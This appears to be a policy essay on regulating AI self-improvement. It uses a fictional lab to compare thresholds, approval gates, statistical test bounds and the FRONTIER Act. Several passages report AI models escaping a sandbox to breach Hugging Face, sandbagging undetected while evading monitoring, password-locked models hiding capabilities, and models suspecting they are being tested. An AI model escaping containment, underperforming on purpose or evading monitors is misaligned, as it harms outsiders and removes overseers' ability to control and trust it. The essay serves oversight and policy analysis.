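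It is also the easiest to avoid, because having one employee click "approve" may be enough. An employee who approves 200 experiments in an eight-hour day has 144 seconds for each. The word "itself" creates a second loophole. Larkfield's agents train a new model rather than change their own, so on a literal reading they never improve themselves, even if the new model takes over their job. A careful drafter would write "itself or a successor" and count human approval only if the person had the time and knowledge to refuse.

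A rule that required permission for any self-improvement, whatever the system's size or capability, would cover many systems that nobody worries about. Spam filters retrain themselves on new messages, and DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. The rule would therefore need a minimum size or level of capability, which brings back some of the problems of measuring them.

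### The share and speed of AI research

The fourth approach looks at the laboratory as a whole and asks how much of its research AI does, or how much faster the research goes as a result. Share and speed are easy to confuse. Suppose that AI does a share $s$ of the work at $k$ times the human pace, and that people do the rest as before. If the steps have to follow one another, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

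$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}.$$

If AI did half the research work ten times as fast as people do, research as a whole would go only 1.8 times as fast, because people would still take as long over the other half. At the same tenfold speed, AI would have to do about 89 per cent of the work for research to go five times as fast, which is the speed OpenAI uses for its Critical level. A law that applied once AI did half the research would therefore start to apply far earlier than one that used OpenAI's Critical level.

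A speed rule fits the feared outcome better than the other rules do, because the fear is that fast progress would outrun testing and oversight. It also applies however a company divides the work among its models. But it applies late, since six months at five times the 2024 pace would bring two and a half years of progress at the 2024 pace before the threshold counts as crossed. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* makes the same objection, with an estimate of about three years, and adds that OpenAI's framework defines neither a generation of progress nor "several months". According to the critique, Anthropic has used a twofold threshold instead. That would apply sooner, but an authority might struggle to prove that a company had crossed it. Even with its unusual access to Anthropic, METR could only place the company's acceleration within a wide range around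 twofold.

The critique proposes a simpler threshold, which is to stop when a model can complete, half the time, tasks that would take a person two months, as METR measures them. It picks two months on the grounds that a good researcher needs about that long to write a paper that a leading conference will accept. This is a capability test, and the critique admits that the figure is somewhat arbitrary. But an outsider can check whether a model has reached it, which makes it more useful in a statute than a well-chosen concept that nobody can measure.

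A company close to a speed limit could hold back results for a while, or credit the acceleration to its staff and new chips. These explanations are hard to refute because they are often partly true, as with OpenAI's recent gains in pretraining. If the rule used AI's share of the work instead, Larkfield could lower its figure by hiring people to do small tasks.

### Larkfield's systems under each rule

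The table shows how one version of each rule would apply to the three systems, assuming that Larkfield's main model is about as good at AI research as Astra.

| System | More than $10^{26}$ operations | OpenAI's High level | Retrains itself or a successor unattended | Research at twice the 2024 pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant | Yes | No | No | Unlikely on its own |
| Agents with human sign-off | Yes | No | No, if the sign-off is genuine | Possibly |
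| Unattended loop | Not for 980 nights | Not until a new version does well enough in the tests | Yes | No, while it adds little to the company's research |

The agents probably do the most to speed up development of the next frontier model, but only the compute rule is certain to cover them. That rule is equally certain to cover the assistant. The loop may be an interesting toy or the start of something dangerous, and only the conduct rule singles it out.

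A sensible statute would use the rules for different purposes. Compute is a good enough basis for deciding which companies must report to the authority. A conduct rule can forbid unattended loops above some modest size unless the authority has approved them. To cover the agents, the law would have to regulate how a company uses its newest model in research, which none of these four rules does directly.

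### Would broad wording outlaw today's models?

Reason's objection to the Sanders–Casar bill can be checked against Astra. The bill's list of forbidden traits includes the ability to hack into computers and to deceive humans. OpenAI reports that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could also underperform on purpose without being detected. The bill requires only one of the listed traits, and on a plain reading Astra has at least two.

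The AI research trait is harder to apply, because companies use the same words for very different things. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says, "We are not there yet." Yet Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says AI systems "are automating the research and development of AI itself". A prosecutor could quote the policy document to show that Anthropic's models "automate" AI research, and the defence could quote *When AI builds itself* in reply.

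The objection is valid for the wording "automate or greatly accelerate". Some supporters of the bill may accept that result because they think today's models are dangerous enough to withdraw. Those supporters should argue openly for withdrawal, because customers would lose products they already use.

The objection fails against wording as narrow as Khanna's, but a rule that narrow would have no effect yet. By the time it did, agents like Larkfield's might have done most of the work. Regulating use avoids much of this dilemma, because the law could let a model keep writing software for a bank while barring it from the project to design its own successor.

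### Why a gate at release comes too late

A rule about use inside the laboratory has to apply before the product goes on sale. Suppose Larkfield finishes training its new model on 1 December 2026 and plans to launch it on 1 March 2027. During those 90 days, the agents can run on the new model and work on the next one. If an authority gave its decision the day before launch, the model would already have done three months of research.

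If the authority refused permission, Larkfield would lose the sales but could keep using the model internally. With no customers to serve, it might have more chips for research. A company that cared only about building the most powerful system could decide never to release a model, so a release gate would never apply to it.

Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026, according to a post by Amodei recounted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Holding a model back protects the public from misuse, but the developer can still use it in the meantime.

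An unreleased model can also harm outsiders directly. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that models OpenAI was testing had escaped from their sandbox and compromised part of the platform's working infrastructure. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to help check what had happened, and METR and Redwood Research to assess how the models had behaved (OpenAI, 2026).

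Amodei attributes the incident to a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, without being asked to. He accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could have caused a catastrophe. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but he says that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at his own company.

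The breach is strong evidence against relying on a release gate, which would not yet have applied because the models were still in testing. It is weaker evidence about self-improvement, since the agents were attacking computers rather than building a successor. A law that required permission only before a company used a model in its own business might also have applied too late. The authority would need to set conditions for the tests themselves, such as how well the sandbox must isolate a model.

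### Permission before training

Belfield suggests introducing the earliest gate, approval before training, in stages. Companies would start by notifying the government of large training runs. Later they would also have to submit their security and testing plans and a risk assessment, perhaps as a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the run is acceptably safe). Eventually a regulator would have to approve each run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Belfield expects the extra burden to be small because companies already plan such expensive runs carefully.

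Approval before training is the only check that applies before a dangerous model exists for anyone to steal or misuse, but it is also the one made when the authority knows least. The authority can inspect Larkfield's security, staff and plans for stopping the run, but it can only guess at what the model will be able to do. A permit at this stage therefore makes most sense as approval of the laboratory, with a second decision once there is a model to examine.

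In 2024, Belfield expected each company to do frontier runs only once or twice a year. Developers now do much of the work of improving a model after pretraining, in many smaller runs. Requiring a permit for every smaller run would bring the authority more applications than it could handle, but if only the big runs needed permits, it would never learn of Larkfield's loop.

### Permission before internal use

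When a company wants to start using a model internally, the model can already be tested and has not yet had much chance to help build its successor. OpenAI's handling of Astra suggests that requiring approval at this point is workable. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it, followed by a period of restricted use before Astra became widely available inside the company as a coding agent. OpenAI monitored all of the model's work with tools and paused work that did not comply with the new safeguards. It took these steps with a model it was about to sell, so the burden was evidently bearable.

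*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would apply at this stage and earlier. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use a new one internally. They would not need approval to proceed, but the government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports giving the government this power. He belongs to the forecasting group AI Futures Project and wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible. Amodei hopes a well-defined procedure can prevent arbitrary decisions, but Lifland doubts it can, because the science of risk assessment leaves so much to judgement.

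An approval rule would instead require the company to act first, which matters most for internal use. Outsiders can see a product launch and complain about it, but nobody outside Larkfield would know that its agents had switched to a new model on 1 December. If the authority had to act first, it would often not know there was anything to act on. A power to halt internal use can work only if companies must report that use in advance or inspectors are already on site.

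### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei's most specific proposal is a 60-to-90-day wait before a company uses a new model to improve future ones. The wait would apply only to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. Safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

The wait limits the speed of self-improvement by setting a minimum time between one generation and the next. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year in which each model helped to build the next, and a 60-day wait would allow about six. The wait makes a modest difference while each generation takes many months to develop. It would slow development most during runaway self-improvement, when the time between generations would otherwise shrink to weeks.

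Anthropic will impose a shorter wait on itself, of 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and may lengthen the period, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A 14-day wait would allow 26 generations a year, so it would hardly limit the pace of development. It is mainly useful as a test of whether a company can keep its best model from improving future models while using it for other work. Congress would need to know that before requiring any company to wait longer.

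In Lifland's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five. If Anthropic's 14 days applied throughout, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The estimates are very uncertain, and those for the longer wait are generous because Lifland assumed it would apply to every small improvement. The delays are short partly because research continues with older models during the wait. Lifland considers them inadequate, as will anyone who thinks safety research needs years.

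He would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Amodei prefers to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and would leave an agency to set the thresholds. A cap would be easier to inspect, because chips are easier to count than capabilities are to measure. It would also limit Larkfield's agents directly, whichever model they ran on, because their experiments need chips. But it would limit harmless experiments as much as dangerous ones, and a company that found more efficient methods could speed up again without exceeding the cap.

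The exemption for safety work is the weakest part of the waiting period. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work and that outsiders cannot check. The objection about checking is partly out of date, because Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have roughly the same access as an employee. It is harder to answer the objection that Anthropic sets the definition, because some work serves both safety and other purposes. For example, if a new model finds a bug in the code that trains both a safety monitor and the next flagship model, fixing it helps both. A statute could limit the exemption to projects registered in advance and let the evaluators read the logs.

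"Significantly greater capabilities" also needs careful definition. A developer could release a slightly better model every month and argue that no single step was significant, even though twelve steps of 5 per cent compound to an improvement of 80 per cent. It could also declare an unfinished version complete, keep training during the 14- or 90-day wait, and then use the much stronger final version immediately. Both loopholes would be closed by a rule that restarts the wait whenever a new version is much more capable than the last one that completed its full wait.

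## What would a developer have to prove, and can tests prove it?

In spring 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order requiring advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, much like a new medicine. The White House later appeared to soften this position, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026), which argues against pre-approval.

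The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for a stated use once the evidence meets its standard. Approval doesn't prove that the drug is safe, and the FDA sometimes withdraws the drug later. An AI authority could aim for something similar, but it would need a standard and tests that can show whether a system meets it. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) contains one of the most detailed designs for such a process, adapted from the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new types of aircraft.

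### An application, step by step

Suppose the fictional company Larkfield wants to train a new main model, run its team of research agents on it, and eventually sell it.

The application starts with the intended use, because the use determines the tests. If only a few trusted employees can reach a model, the authority can worry less about bias than if the public can. If anyone can download it, testers need to find out what it does after strangers have retrained it. General-purpose models fit this scheme badly. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) observe in *An FDA for AI?* that drug approval depends on a well-defined thing to approve, the molecule. Larkfield's agents consist of a model, the software around it, and a set of tools and passwords, and changing any of these can change what the agents can do. "AI research" would therefore be too vague a use, and Larkfield would have to write something like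 "planning and running training experiments of up to $10^{23}$ operations each, on one cluster, without internet access, with a member of staff approving each experiment".

Before training, Larkfield would also forecast the model's test scores at several points during the run, with margins of error. The authority would compare the forecasts with the results during training. It could stop the run if, a third of the way through, the model already matched the best in the world and seemed likely to improve much further. Salvador argues that this gives a company good reason to forecast accurately, because a forecast that is too high commits it to expensive security and one that is too low may get the run paused. The requirement suits self-improving systems particularly well, since a developer that cannot roughly predict what its next model will be able to do has little basis for calling it safe.

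The developer would also have to show at this stage that the model is secure, because a thief who copied it would not be bound by the authority's conditions. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for AI models, and the highest are meant to withstand hostile states. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Salvador proposes that the authority certify data centres in advance for models up to a given level.

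While the model trains, the authority writes a list of requirements, and Larkfield writes a plan for testing each one. Aviation rules show how exact such a list can be. An aircraft's emergency lights must have power for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing, and the FAA added 32 special conditions for the Airbus A380 alone. A similarly exact requirement for Larkfield might be that staff can stop every agent within one minute. But aviation regulators have decades of accidents to draw on. Salvador considers the lack of a comparable list for AI perhaps the most serious obstacle to approval, because a model could meet every requirement and still do harm in a way nobody had thought to list.

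Larkfield then tests what the model can do at its best. The testers should give it whatever tools, prompts and further training its users could give it. The authority also has to be sure that it is testing the right model. Researchers have shown that a model can imitate a weaker one unless the prompt contains a password, and a dishonest company could submit a model like that. Volkswagen did the equivalent with 11 million diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions in laboratory tests but not in normal driving. Regulators learned the truth in August 2015 from an employee who ignored supervisors' instructions, which is a good argument for protecting whistleblowers at AI companies.

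To test safeguards, testers assume that the model could do harm and measure how well the safeguards prevent it. They try to get round the model's refusals, move files out of the sandbox and get forbidden actions past the monitoring. Testing the shutdown controls on idle agents would show very little, so testers could interrupt the agents at unpredictable moments during long jobs. They would then look for anything still running, including work that the agents had started on other machines.

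Finally, the authority checks Larkfield's results by repeating a sample of the tests, preferably without telling the company which ones. It may also run tests that Larkfield has never seen. The FAA likewise has its own pilots fly a new aircraft to verify the maker's data. Reviewers of an AI system would need full access to the model, including its internal workings, not just the access a customer gets.

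### From test results to a decision

Larkfield would present its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that operators of nuclear power plants also have to make. Salvador suggests goal structuring notation, which engineers have used for submarines, railways and air traffic control. It lays out the argument as a tree, with a claim at the top such as "the agents can run experiments for six months without causing serious harm outside the company". Larkfield then divides this claim by the ways harm could occur. The agents might break out of the sandbox, they might sabotage the next model, an employee might misuse them, or an outsider might steal the model. Larkfield has to show that each of these is sufficiently unlikely, and it keeps dividing the claims until evidence, such as the results of an escape test, can support each one directly.

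This layout makes gaps easier to find because reviewers can check what supports each claim and whether the branches cover everything. It can also make a weak argument look complete. Larkfield's claim that the agents would not sabotage the next model may depend on tests in which the agents behaved well, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models often suspect that a task is a test. Reviewers should therefore give less weight to good behaviour in artificial settings than to barriers that would hold however the model behaved.

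*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes that the regulator could approve, approve with conditions, or refuse. If the evidence fell short, Belfield would also let the regulator ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Under Salvador's scheme, Larkfield would have to repeat a large sample of the tests after further training, so it might prefer to narrow the use instead. For example, if the agents keep failing a test of how they behave on the internet, Larkfield could drop internet access from the application.

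An approval would state where Larkfield may use the model and under what conditions, such as outside monitoring, a shutdown procedure and security at the sites that run it. After release, Larkfield would report accidents and near misses and admit inspectors. It would also repeat the capability tests with the latest techniques, because better software around an old model can give it new abilities. The authority could suspend or revoke the approval.

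Few governments could run such a system today. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assesses how well 24 countries have prepared. Most do fairly well on laws and institutions but worse on testing and verification. Fewer than 30 per cent have reasonably stable arrangements for controlling how companies deploy models, or for sharing reports of incidents and near misses.

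### What 30,000 clean trials would show

Suppose one of the requirements is that the agents try to leave their sandbox in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, and that Larkfield's testers have not seen a single attempt. How many tasks do they need to have watched? If the true rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

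$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

So Larkfield needs about 30,000 clean trials. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces bounds of this kind to work by Clopper and Pearson in 1934 and by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. The 95 per cent means that if the agents' true failure rate were 1 in 10,000 or more, a clean run this long would happen at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the agents are safe.

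The table shows how the number of trials grows. The last column assumes that Larkfield runs 1,000 agents, each doing 50 tasks a day, for a total of 18.25 million tasks a year.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 182,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 18,250 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,825 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2,995,731 | 18 |

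Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would allow five failures a day. That may be tolerable if a failure means that an agent opens a file it should have left alone, but it is far too many if a failure means a breach like the one at Hugging Face.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) stresses that many harmful behaviours are common enough for ordinary tests to measure. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100. An authority could therefore set firm numerical limits for frequent faults now, but it would need other kinds of evidence for rare disasters.

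Demanding a perfect record also means that some good systems will fail. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes an exam in which a robot skill had to get through 100 attempts without a safety abort. A skill with a true abort rate of 1 per cent has a 37 per cent chance of passing, yet one skill failed because of a single abort and then almost never aborted in 300 further attempts. Larkfield's exam would also fail some good agents. If its agents really failed only once in 100,000 tasks, ten times better than the requirement, they would still have a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 30,000 trials. Where trials are cheap, it would be sensible to allow one failure. This would raise the number of trials to about 47,400, but agents this good would then pass 92 per cent of the time.

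Software trials can often be run quickly. If each task takes an hour, 1,000 copies of the agents can finish 30,000 tasks in 30 hours. Thinking of 30,000 different tasks is much harder. If the testers write 300 tasks and run each one 100 times, they learn a lot about those 300 tasks. But as a sample of the situations the agents might meet, this is closer to 300 trials than to 30,000, and it supports a bound nearer to 1 in 100.

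Developers' published results are often hard to use in this way. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines how developers report rates at or near zero. An OpenAI figure came from repeated attempts at one task, while an Anthropic figure counted tasks that the model could try 30 times each. In a report on Google's Gemini, the tests allowed between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on the difficulty. None of these counts can directly replace $n$ in the formula, and a "0%" reported without the number of attempts supports no bound. An application form should therefore require the number of trials, how the testers chose them, and what they counted as a failure, which would add almost no work for developers.

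### When the bound lapses

The bound applies to one system, used the way the testers used it. If Larkfield retrains the agents, the 30,000 trials were run on a system it no longer uses.

A change of setting can matter just as much. Suppose the agents misbehave only when they find a password left in a file, and then only one time in 50. If 1 in 1,000 of the test tasks contains such a password, the overall failure rate in testing is 1 in 50,000, and Larkfield has a 55 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 honestly run trials without a failure. If passwords turn up in 1 in 20 tasks on its real network, the same agents will fail there at a rate of 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the limit they have apparently met.

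Attackers make this worse. Testers sample the possible requests, but someone who wants to misuse a model keeps trying until a request works, then reuses and shares it. Random tests will rarely find a weakness that only one prompt in a million reveals, but an attacker who knows the prompt can exploit it every time.

### Evidence beyond trials

Other industries approve things that nobody could test 30,000 times. Salvador notes that the FAA's rules for commercial space launches limit the expected number of casualties to 0.0001. Engineers calculate this figure from how debris falls, toxic gas spreads and blasts travel, and they can do so for a rocket that has never flown because the same physics applies. AI developers have no comparable theory of how training determines a model's behaviour, so they depend heavily on trials. Research into how models work could therefore eventually do more for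 approval than larger tests.

Several layers of protection can also reduce the number of trials needed, at least on paper. Suppose harm occurs only if an agent attempts to escape and a monitor misses the attempt. With 299 clean trials of each, Larkfield can argue that each fails less than once in 100 trials, and so that both fail together less than once in 10,000. It would then have reached the limit with 598 trials instead of 30,000. But this assumes that the two failures are independent. If the monitor is a copy of the same model, whatever misleads the agent may well mislead the monitor too. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* describes a bound from 2020 that drops this assumption and, in this case, adds the trials of the two layers. The result is 3/598, or about 1 in 200. To claim 1 in 10,000, Larkfield would need separate evidence that the layers fail for different reasons, and an authority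 should insist on it.

Experience after release can supply more trials. At 50,000 tasks a day, the agents would complete 30,000 in real use before the end of their first day. This is a good reason to approve a limited release first and a wider one later, provided that staff notice the failures and the company can repair the damage. But releasing a system is not an acceptable way to learn about failures that could kill many people or put the system beyond human control, so the authority has to make its decision about those risks before it has this data.

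### Tests that do not exist yet

So far the requirement has been something testers can count, but nobody has agreed what to count for self-improvement itself. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework for frontier AI. Khan (2026) examined it line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan found that metrics for recursive self-improvement and for loss of control do not yet exist, and concluded that a duty to monitor self-improvement cannot bind anyone until they do. Under OpenAI's framework, a federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would develop these metrics together with the companies it would measure.

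Since June, OpenAI and METR have both published measurements of how much AI speeds up research. This weakens the finding a little, but the two use different methods, and neither has established a threshold at which self-improvement becomes dangerous. An approval law would need that threshold even more than a monitoring law does. Under OpenAI's framework, a missing test would not delay a release, because the evaluators could not block a model and the developer could proceed once their deadline had passed. An authority whose consent was required would have to either refuse every application or approve some without knowing what level of self-improvement was dangerous.

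Supporters of approval can reply that a legal requirement would lead developers to fund the missing tests. Salvador argues that developers who need a certificate have a reason to invent better and cheaper ways of earning one. Carpenter and Ezell give this argument some theoretical support. A regulator usually wants more evidence than a company would collect for its own purposes, so a company that could be refused approval tests more than it otherwise would. The approval decision itself costs little compared with these tests.

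The reply is persuasive for tests that a developer expects to pass. A company has much less reason to pay for a test that might show its most valuable system to be uncontrollable. Drug regulation also relied partly on science produced elsewhere. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the FDA's phased drug testing owed a great deal to cancer research, especially at the publicly funded National Cancer Institute. An approval law would probably work better if it charged developers a fee and spent the money on tests that they do not control. Developing those tests would still take time, and Congress cannot set the date by which researchers will know how to measure loss of control.

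### Approving a system that keeps changing

Suppose now that Larkfield has its tests, the authority takes 90 days to review an application, and Larkfield's agents produce a new version of the system every week. About thirteen new versions would appear during one review. If Larkfield waited for each decision before switching versions, it could adopt about four new versions a year instead of 52.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, favour approval but warn that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. Automation would help with part of the work. Salvador expects many tests to be expensive to build but cheap to repeat, so computers could retest each version overnight. People would still have to find new ways to attack the safeguards and decide whether the safety case was sound.

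Frequent retesting also gives bad versions more chances to pass by luck. If every weekly version has a failure rate exactly at the limit, and so a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes within a year is $1-0.95^{52}$, or 93 per cent. An authority that reviews many versions therefore has to demand stronger evidence for each one, or count the earlier failures against the version that passes.

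The FDA has dealt with a smaller version of this problem in medical devices. Suppose a company sells AI software that detects signs of disease in chest scans, and wants to retrain it whenever hospitals buy new scanners. Normally, the company would need to make a new submission for each significant change. In December 2022, Congress amended medical device law to allow predetermined change control plans. The FDA can approve such a plan together with the device, and the company can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

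The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the company's plan describe each planned change and its effect on performance. The plan should also set out how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test it against pass marks fixed in advance, and deliver the update. It should then assess the risks and benefits of the changes. The FDA's August 2025 version recommends the same contents.

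These plans are narrow. The FDA recommends that each one cover a limited number of specific changes that the company can test, and the device must stay within its intended use. A plan could let the software learn to read images from a new scanner, for example, but not start recommending treatments. The FDA will consider plans for software that updates itself, and it suggests that companies define the range of those updates. A company that makes a significant change outside its plan will probably need to apply again, and the FDA can seek an injunction or seize the product if the company breaks the rules.

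Larkfield could write a similar plan for its unattended loop, in which a small model trains itself every night. The plan would let the model train on its own mathematics exercises, using at most $10^{23}$ operations a night, with no internet access. Each new version would have to score below a set level in tests of hacking and AI research, and stop when told to. If a version fails, the previous one returns to service and an alarm alerts the staff. An authority could reasonably approve this plan once and let the loop run for months, so approval and self-improvement can be compatible.

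However, the authority would have to keep changing the tests. A loop that keeps only the versions that pass will gradually select for passing, and after a few hundred nights a good result may show only that the model has adapted to the test. The FDA's guidance addresses the simplest form of this problem by keeping test data separate from training data. That is not enough here, because test results decide which version is kept, even if the model never sees the questions.

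Larkfield's research agents are a harder case, because no change control plan in the FDA's sense could cover open-ended self-improvement. Such a plan lists the changes in advance, while the agents are meant to find improvements that nobody has thought of. If the plan allowed only listed changes, the agents could tune existing methods but not invent new ones. If it allowed "any change that improves performance", the authority would be approving systems it knew nothing about.

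The authority could still limit the agents' working conditions, such as how much computing power they use, which networks they can reach and how often a new version takes over. It could also borrow Salvador's forecasts. Larkfield would predict the range of abilities for its next few versions, continue while the results stayed within that range, and stop to apply again when a version exceeded it. This would let routine improvements proceed quickly while reviewers examined the unexpected ones. But Larkfield would have to stop when its agents had found something unexpectedly powerful, just when it had the strongest commercial reason to continue. The authority would therefore need to see the results as soon as Larkfield did.

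## Who would decide, and who would have to prove what?

Tests often leave doubt about whether a system is safe, so the law has to assign the burden of proof. An approval regime requires the developer to show that its system is safe enough, while a halting power requires the government to show that the system is dangerous. The Khanna and Sanders–Casar bills put the burden on the developer, but most other proposals in Washington, including one that Anthropic drafted, put it on the government.

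### One model under both rules

Suppose Larkfield has tested its new research agents on 10,000 tasks, and they tried to leave the sandbox once. The limit is again 1 attempt in 10,000 tasks. The true rate could plausibly be as low as 1 in 195,000 or as high as 1 in 2,100 (a 90 per cent confidence interval).

Larkfield cannot show that the rate is below the limit. Even a run with no attempts would not have been enough, because it would have to cover about 30,000 tasks. But the government cannot show that the rate is above the limit. Agents exactly at the limit would make three or more attempts in 10,000 tasks about 8 per cent of the time, and four or more about 2 per cent, so the government would need to see at least four to meet the usual 5 per cent standard. If there are zero to three attempts, neither side can prove its case, so the model stays off the market under an approval requirement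 but goes on sale under a halting power.

Either rule can lead to the wrong decision. Agents that try to break out three times as often as the limit allows would still make fewer than four attempts 65 per cent of the time, so a government that had to prove danger to this standard would usually fail to stop them. Agents that try a tenth as often as the limit allows could not earn approval on 10,000 tasks, but Larkfield can correct that mistake cheaply by running more. Requiring approval gives it a reason to do so, whereas if the government must prove danger, Larkfield does better to stop testing while the result is still unclear. This is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer, which has the model, the chips and the staff.

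How much evidence should either side need? Let $p$ be the probability that the model is dangerous, $H$ the harm it would then do, and $B$ the cost of holding back a safe model. Blocking it has the lower expected cost when

$$pH > (1-p)B \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{B}{B+H}.$$

If a 90-day delay costs Larkfield and its customers \$100 million and a disaster would cost \$10 billion, blocking deployment is worthwhile once the probability of danger exceeds about 1 per cent. A regulator who had to show that danger was more likely than not would wait far too long. If the harm would cost no more than the delay, however, the threshold is at least 50 per cent, and it makes sense to wait for strong evidence before blocking. The argument for requiring approval therefore applies to catastrophes and does not justify making developers prove that a model never gives bad tax advice.

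### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill on halting power is the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It has not become law and is with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page.

Developers would not need permission, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm to which the model contributes by helping someone make or release a weapon, by committing a cyberattack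 or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control.

The word "imminent" may add little. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so "present or impending" describes the risk, not the catastrophe. The Secretary could therefore argue that a model presents an imminent risk as soon as the danger is foreseeable and material, even if the disaster is years away. Larkfield's lawyers would reply that Congress must have meant something by "imminent". The sponsors should settle this in the text, because much of the bill's strength depends on it.

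One attempt to leave a sandbox does not by itself threaten 50 people, but suppose the agent had also begun to probe a hospital's network. On 1 March 2027, the day of the launch, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a "preliminary determination" of danger. Larkfield would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary decided there was no time. Larkfield would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. The provisional order would lapse by 15 April at the latest. A final order issued on 10 April would last until 9 July, and the Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal.

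At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define the phrase, but in federal contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. Four escape attempts in 10,000 tasks would easily meet that standard. The Secretary may also choose the hearing officer. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it, and could overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The government's burden of proof is therefore light. A Secretary worried about Larkfield's agents could probably stop them, but the Secretary could also let the launch go ahead without giving any reasons.

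### What the verifiers would do

The bill relies on outside experts to alert the Secretary. A "very large" developer, with more than \$5 billion in revenue and at least \$10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an independent verifier licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce. The verifier could see unredacted records and would report at least every six months. The verifier would have seven days to tell the Under Secretary if new information overturned an earlier conclusion, and 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary.

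Verifiers would judge whether a developer's safeguards reduce a model's catastrophic risk enough that its expected benefits outweigh it. They would therefore have to estimate the benefits as well as the risk, and a more profitable or useful model could pass with weaker safeguards. Verifiers could recommend changes but not block a release.

FAI, a think tank that supports the bill, argues that this division of labour uses specialists' expertise and avoids freezing technical standards into law. The government would license the specialists and step in only in an emergency. This sensibly addresses the shortage of experts in government. But a company that spent \$20 billion on a model for its own research and sold nothing would have no revenue, so it would not count as very large. The Secretary could still halt its work, but would have no verifier to warn of a problem.

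The bill usefully extends orders to successors of self-improving systems. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order against one model also covers modified versions and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs or weights. Larkfield could not escape an order by distilling the halted agents into a new model, but it might if the agents had designed a successor that was trained on other data. The bill lets the Under Secretary raise its threshold of $10^{26}$ operations but gives no power to lower it as training becomes more efficient.

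### Objections and the November revision

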